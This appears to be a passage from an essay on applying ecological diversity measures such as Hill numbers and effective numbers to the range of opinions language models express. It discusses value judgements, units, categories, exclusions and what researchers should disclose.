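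Newman and Peres-Neto distinguish value judgements, such as how much rare species should count, from technical requirements, such as the replication principle or a correction for sample size. The distinction is useful but not always clear. For example, they treat choosing between subtraction and division to calculate beta diversity as a value judgement. This is reasonable for effective numbers, where the two methods measure different things. But subtracting Gini–Simpson indices is a poor way to measure how much prompts differ, whatever the researcher values.

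Newman and Peres-Neto also draw the wrong value judgement from Simpson's index. Because a species with share $p$ contributes $p^2$ to the index, they infer that it gives priority to dominant species. But the sum of these squares measures concentration, which is the opposite of diversity. In model A, the dominant view contributes 0.64 of the total of 0.65, so the surest way to raise the effective number is to make that view less common. At high orders, the dominant view's share largely determines the diversity score, but increasing that share lowers the score.

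Hurlbert warned against treating these weights as measures of importance. Ecologists had criticised Shannon's index as insensitive to rare species that may matter a great deal to an ecosystem. Hurlbert compared this to rejecting a tree's weight as a measure because it is insensitive to the leaves. On this view, an index describes a set of shares, and the value judgement lies in choosing that index to rank or train models. This seems mostly right, with one exception.

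### The standard inside the formula

The exception is that every Hill number has a built-in idea of what the most diverse distribution looks like. Eguchi, Komori and Saigusa (2026), in *Hill numbers for organisms and observers in space*, make this visible by defining Hill numbers relative to a reference, which gives each category a baseline weight $r_i$. At order 1 the formula is

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}\right)$$

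The ordinary Hill number sets every reference value $r_i$ to 1, so equal shares score highest. Eguchi and colleagues use other reference values, such as how many animals each site can support. If a researcher uses the public's opinion shares, the highest score is 1, and only a model whose shares match the public's reaches it. The next table applies both versions to a question on which the public splits 95 to 5.

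| Model's shares | Ordinary effective number | Score relative to the public |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 2 | 0.44 |
| 95%, 5% | 1.22 | 1 |
| 100%, 0% | 1 | 0.95 |

The evenly split model falls from first place to last. An ordinary index rises whenever answers shift from a common view to a rarer one, whatever the views are, as long as the rarer view stays rarer. Jost notes that economists have a similar principle for the concentration of wealth. The case for spreading wealth more equally doesn't automatically apply to opinions, since some opinions are common because there are good reasons to hold them.

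### The case for borrowing from ecology

Tuomisto points out that the logic of species diversity applies to any types or categories of interest. An index that satisfies the replication principle for species therefore also satisfies it for opinions, whether or not opinions resemble species in other ways.

By borrowing ecologists' formulas, language model researchers get a common unit and have to state the order, which a measure such as average pairwise distance leaves implicit. They also avoid repeating known mistakes, such as using a similarity measure that makes two models with no views in common look 99% alike. Researchers can test a new index in minutes by splitting every view into two equal halves and checking whether the score doubles. Ecologists have also worked out how to compare samples that are not equally complete, but few studies of language models do this.

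Researchers who reject these tools will still use some other measure, and that measure also involves value judgements, even if they don't explain why they chose it. The papers that Estève and colleagues surveyed rarely justified the choice of measure.

*Ecological Diversity* attributes part of the excess of indices to ecologists and other scientists borrowing them from one another's fields without enough thought about how the fields differ. The same mistake is possible when using ecological indices to measure the values that language models express.

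### Where opinions differ from species

Ecologists can usually count individual organisms, but opinions have no natural unit to count, so a diversity index for opinions can depend on the unit the researcher chooses. Suppose a model gives 50 short answers that each make one claim for expanding car-free streets, and 50 long answers that each make nine claims for keeping current access. If the researcher counts answers, the shares are equal and the effective number at order 1 is 2. If the researcher counts claims, the shares are 10% and 90% and the effective number is 1.38. Ecologists have a milder form of this problem because they can measure abundance by number or by weight. Hurlbert notes that bacteria may dominate the result if they use number, and trees if they use weight.

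The judge also creates the categories it sorts answers into. Biologists disagree about what a species is, but how recently two birds shared an ancestor doesn't depend on the definition a biologist uses. The distinction between "expand broadly" and "expand with exemptions" has no comparable fact behind it. When one language model sorts another's answers, both may miss the same distinction, and the index would not show it.

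A larger difference is that prompts can create the diversity being measured, whereas a trap may catch some beetles more easily than others but cannot create them. A developer could give a model a hidden instruction to pick at random from a list of 20 positions, and its effective number would approach 20. Developers trying to maximise the index would have an incentive to do this, even though the model would have learned nothing new and users would get arbitrary answers.

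Opinions can also contradict one another, which species cannot do. Similarity matrices cannot record contradiction, because their lowest value, 0, means only that two views have nothing in common. Suppose one model's answers all support closing streets, a third each on grounds of health, noise and cost, while another's are split equally among three incompatible recommendations. If the researcher gives every pair of distinct views a similarity of 0, both models have an effective number of 3, even though only the second model's answers disagree about what the city should do.

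Finally, ecologists have theories that predict diversity. Jost reports that in one simple model of how communities form, the expected effective number of species depends on quantities such as population size and how fast new species arise. No comparable theory seems to exist for a language model's opinions, so a researcher who measures 2.18 effective views cannot check whether that is more or less than expected.

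The arithmetic is still valid despite these differences, and the formulas are worth borrowing. But an effective number of views is nearly meaningless without the unit, the categories and the prompts, whereas an ecologist can often take the unit for granted. The conservationist's assumption that losing variety is bad also needs a separate argument.

### Whether more variety is better

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the worth of variation depends on the task. The four words in the title stand for four situations.

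| Aim | Variation in the answers | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Bad, because it means errors | Madness |
| Usefulness and creativity | Good, because it offers new ideas | Magic |
| Fair representation | Good, because uniformity erases some groups | Sin |
| Safety | Bad, because the model should behave reliably | Heaven |

(The word "sin" refers to the uniformity, and "heaven" does too.)

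A single question can call for consistency in some parts of the answer and variety in others. Answers about managing severe chronic pain, for example, should always give the same facts about drug interactions and dangerous doses but vary in the treatments they suggest. A single index calculated from whole answers would mix variation in facts with variation in recommendations. The question about car-free streets also has a factual part, such as how many streets are already closed. Researchers can measure factual claims and recommendations separately, and the effective number should ideally be 1 for a factual point with one correct answer.

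Dhingra also describes conflicts between the aims. Reward models, which score a model's answers during training, can penalise African American English when developers train them for safety. In medicine, leaving out a patient's age and race may avoid stereotypes but make a diagnosis less accurate. Dhingra does not propose a way to resolve such conflicts, and acknowledges that the list of four aims is incomplete. The framework helps a researcher decide whether variety is desirable, but not how much is enough.

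Kirsten and colleagues take a more favourable view of variety for questions with a correct answer. In their paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they define epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and reasoning routes that a model makes available. A model can be right every time and still narrow what people learn if it always gives the same explanation. For instance, a student may understand why the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$ better from a drawing of nested squares than from algebra.

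Dhingra, by contrast, treats variety in a model's reasoning as a risk, because some reasoning paths lead to wrong answers. The two positions are compatible if researchers count only valid paths. This works much less well for values, because people can check whether a proof is valid but have no similar test for a political recommendation.

### Who draws the boundary

Suppose model B's answers change so that 49 favour expansion, 49 favour current access and two recommend attacking cyclists. The effective number rises from 2 to 3 at order 0, to 2.18 at order 1 and to 2.08 at order 2. Adjusting for similarity doesn't discount the two violent answers, because they resemble none of the others.

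Counting only reasonable views requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues proposed two tests, inconclusive evidence and significant public support, which can conflict. A claim that the evidence has refuted fails the first test but passes the second if enough people believe it. The second test also requires a numerical threshold for "significant". If the public splits 95 to 5, a model should express two views under a 5% threshold but only one under a 10% threshold.

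The problem remains no matter who decides which views to include. A developer may prefer a narrow boundary because it reduces controversy, and a panel that decides by majority vote may exclude an unpopular minority. Researchers who decide for themselves bring their own politics. The researcher should therefore publish the excluded views and how often the model expressed them. If the researcher removed the two violent answers without reporting them, model B would again score exactly 2, and readers would not learn that it sometimes recommends violence.

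### What to disclose

Newman and Peres-Neto ask ecologists to state the values behind their measures and to publish several measures together. They list the judgements behind richness, Shannon's index, Simpson's index and the ways of partitioning diversity. The table below similarly lists the judgements behind the choices made in measuring a language model's views.

| Choice | Value judgement | What to disclose |
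|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether more variety is better for this task | The aim, and what result would count as too much variety |
| Unit | Whether a long answer should count for more than a short one | Whether the study counts answers, claims or mentions |
| Categories | Which differences of opinion matter | The full list of views, who or what sorted the answers, and the error rate |
| Exclusions | Which views are legitimate, and whether declining to answer is a position | The rule, who applied it, and the share of answers it removed |
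| Order $q$ | How much a rare view should count | The shares themselves, or results at orders 0, 1 and 2 |
| Similarity | How far apart two positions are | The matrix or embedding model, and the result without it |
| Prompts | Whose questions matter | The exact wordings, their languages, their source and their weights |
| Sampling | Whether the subject is the model or the product people use | The temperature, other settings, number of answers and estimated coverage |
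| Pooling | Whether each user should see variety, or only users as a whole | Alpha and gamma diversity, with the unit for each |
| Reference | Whose opinions set the standard, or whether equal shares do | The population, survey date and size of each group |
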